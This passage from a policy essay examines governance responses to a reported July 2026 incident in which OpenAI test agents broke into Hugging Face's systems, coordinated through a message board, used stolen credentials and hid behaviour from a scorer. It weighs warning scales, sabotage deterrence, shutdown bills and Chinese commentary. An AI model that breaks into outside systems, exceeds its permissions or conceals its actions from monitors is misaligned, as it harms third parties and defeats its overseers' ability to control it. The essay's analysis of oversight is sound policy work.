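- a definition of loss of control that governments and developers share, with criteria for detecting it
- escalation procedures inside companies, with regular exercises to test them
- government consideration of mandatory reporting, and protection for employees who raise concerns
- containment measures that are fast and flexible.

The recommendation on escalation fits the July intrusion best. OpenAI had the warning in May but no reliable way to get it to the people who could act on it. Since then it has set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who must approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

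Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts list in advance the behaviours that would signal trouble and then look for documented cases of them. The report has seven such indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The documented cases feed into a scale of warning levels:

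| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

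The intrusion is hard to place on this scale. Until 11 July, everything OpenAI could have seen concerned models in training or under test, so this case alone would have stayed at level 1. Two days later the case had most of the features of level 4, including concealment and real harm to another company, although there had been no widespread incidents among ordinary users. The scale is based on the assumption that danger spreads from the laboratory into daily use, but here it went straight from a laboratory into another company's computers. A separate scale for events inside AI companies would deal with this, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' indicators would still be useful for it.

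All these measures have the advantage of not requiring agreement about why the agents misbehaved. But reports and emergency plans only help people respond to a failure they can survive. Somani and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they also ask developers to put alignment first and to build evidence that their systems are safe.

### Agreements and threats between rivals

If rivalry is the cause, states need some way of restraining each other, most obviously an agreement that each side can check the other is keeping. An agreement about pace alone would have missed this kind of failure. Inspectors who counted chips or measured the size of training runs would have noticed nothing odd at OpenAI in July, because the company was running ordinary tests on a model it already had. They would have needed to ask which tests had monitoring and what had happened to the warning in May.

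In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the race as the main source of danger. They doubt that states can rely on trust, and expect the threat of sabotage to deter them instead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to gaining control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, with strikes on its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. To make this deterrence more stable, the three authors want states to spell out how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

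The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on attribution. A missile has a launch site, and its owner usually knows about the launch. In July, OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were inside Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, and both governments had been threatening sabotage, Beijing would have seen a skilled attack by an American system. American officials would have sincerely but wrongly denied it.

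Defenders of deterrence can fairly reply that this is an argument for hotlines and clear rules, which Cold War rivals also needed, and that the threat is meant to stop a bid for dominance, not to prevent a botched test. But a state would have to recognize the bid in time, and outsiders had never heard of the model behind most of the July attack.

Threats of sabotage would also make incident reports harder to get. OpenAI's account revealed that it had a capable unreleased model and described where its defences had failed. A company that expected foreign agents to use such information would publish less of it, and its government might require it to. Openness carries risks even without such threats. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that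 others could study them. Those details would help defenders but could also help attackers. Because developers train models partly on public text, later models might also learn from them which safeguards to expect.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for getting ahead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which progress would be extremely fast. A country that reached this stage only two months before its rival would have to hurry through the most dangerous part. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to work on alignment and still finish first. He therefore wanted much stricter secrecy at American laboratories and, eventually, a government-led project.

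On this argument, loss of control is a real danger, and a lead over rivals gives the leader time to prevent it. The objection is that a lead does not itself solve the problem. If alignment needs 30 months of work and the leader is 24 months ahead, its rival catches up before the work is done, and the leader then has to choose between deploying a system it cannot trust and giving up the lead. Nobody knows whether alignment will take six months, 30 months or much longer. The leader may also have to do less safety work to get ahead.

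Seeking a two-year American lead also conflicts with deterrence. On Hendrycks and colleagues' account, such a lead would provoke China to sabotage the project, so a government cannot easily follow both pieces of advice.

The July case also suggests that extra time is useful only if somebody recognizes the problem. About six weeks passed between the first warnings at OpenAI and the day the agents rebuilt their message board. The company had time to investigate, but the people who decided to resume the tests did not know they needed to. A supporter of Aschenbrenner could plausibly answer that staff at a company with a comfortable lead would be more willing to follow up an odd observation, and OpenAI did accept delays once it understood what had happened. But if a model hid its behaviour from people as well as from a scorer, staff would be less likely to notice the problem.

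A later RAND paper is less tied to any one strategy. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarizes its advice as spending money now to keep the country's options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. This advice sensibly allows for the possibility that a government may learn something about alignment that changes what it wants to do.

### Better training and limits on what companies build

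Someone who thinks the agents' aim was the main problem will want to change the aim, or to stop building systems whose aims nobody can check. OpenAI has begun on the first by expanding its use of graders that look at how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. The graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Other training is meant to teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

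Such training could have mattered in July, since 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from the set that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that knew when to give up would have had less reason to look for help. But training could make break-ins much rarer and still not prevent them. Suppose it cut the chance that an agent breaks into another system from one in 100 attempts to one in 10,000. Over 30,000 attempts, the chance of at least one break-in would still be about 95 percent. A single break-in could matter a great deal, because in July the agents that found a way through also told the others.

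Engineers usually respond to an accident by finding the fault and training or designing it away. But an agent may learn to hide its faults, so fewer incidents do not prove that this has worked. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, and says its priority is methods that also work against unforeseen forms of misalignment.

Limits on what companies build avoid this problem because they do not depend on knowing a model's aims. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic has called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

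A ban on superintelligence would have made no difference to the July intrusion, because the models were far from superintelligent. A limit low enough to have stopped them would also have stopped much ordinary research. A country that adopted any such limit alone would face the objection that its rivals might not do the same. People who favour limits because they fear misalignment therefore still need the agreements and inspections that people who blame the race propose.

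### What Congress proposed

Before the intrusion, the US government had mostly treated advanced AI as a dangerous tool. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, 2026). The concern was that hackers could use them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). President Trump also ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release, under a framework that Transformer describes as voluntary. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request over national security fears. These measures concerned who would get a model once it was on sale, but the model that did most of the damage in July was never going to be sold.

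The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes much closer to treating the system as an actor. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its reportable incidents also include interference with a lawful shutdown and a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring.

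The bill's remedies are those of emergency planning. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to shut such a system down, and they would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. After determining that an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step. A company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

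The bill leaves it unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the July intrusion. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled test to find its flaws). OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, but they attacked a company that had nothing to do with it. The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything in public, which probably explains the wording.

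A shutdown power would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI could stop the agents as soon as it knew what they were doing. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as saying that AI systems are "not yet at the point" of grabbing computers and resisting shutdown. Gates prefers mandatory monitoring. The evidence from July supports his preference, because monitoring was what was missing, although the agents did grab some computers. The case for a shutdown requirement rests on later systems, and a shutdown mechanism is easier to build in before anybody needs it.

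Another bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to the insider approach. It would direct the government's standards agency to develop ways of tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access. Knowing whose agents it was dealing with would have helped Hugging Face, but agents that use stolen credentials, as these did, may not identify themselves honestly.

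None of these proposals had become law by 19 November. In September, the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried to pass by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can defeat (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the chances of such bills in 2027, though Trump had said before the election that he would veto Democratic legislation.

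### What the Communist Party's journal wrote

Zhong Yan's July commentary appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, three days after OpenAI's disclosure. It combines two of the descriptions. Zhong Yan explains the agents' behaviour with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth to do it. That is an argument about a system's goals. But Zhong Yan blames the United States, arguing that its market-led approach pays too little attention to safety and makes it very likely that AI will "go off the rails".

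A longer essay followed in the journal itself on 16 November, Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that people don't expect, which could even threaten human survival. Few scholars who hold the state-centred view would put it so strongly. The passage ends a paragraph on forged videos, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, so Qing Yuan presents loss of control as one of several dangers that no country can handle alone.

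Qing Yuan explains the lack of cooperation between countries entirely by what states do. In this account, certain unnamed countries have imposed export controls, formed exclusive clubs and stretched the idea of national security to cover AI. As a result, the great powers trust each other less and make little progress on military AI or joint risk assessments. This is close to a security dilemma, although Qing Yuan blames only one side.

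*Qiushi*'s website summarized yet another set of remedies on 27 November in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System"). It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. These measures would fit well with Somani and colleagues' position. It does not propose a pause or a limit on AI capabilities, and it recommends that governments leave industry room to experiment.

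It suggests that rivals start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That is sensible if there is plenty of time. If the warning about human survival is right, the joint risk assessments that Qing Yuan describes as stalled are more urgent than any of these projects. The two governments would also need them if one country's agents ever broke into the other's systems.
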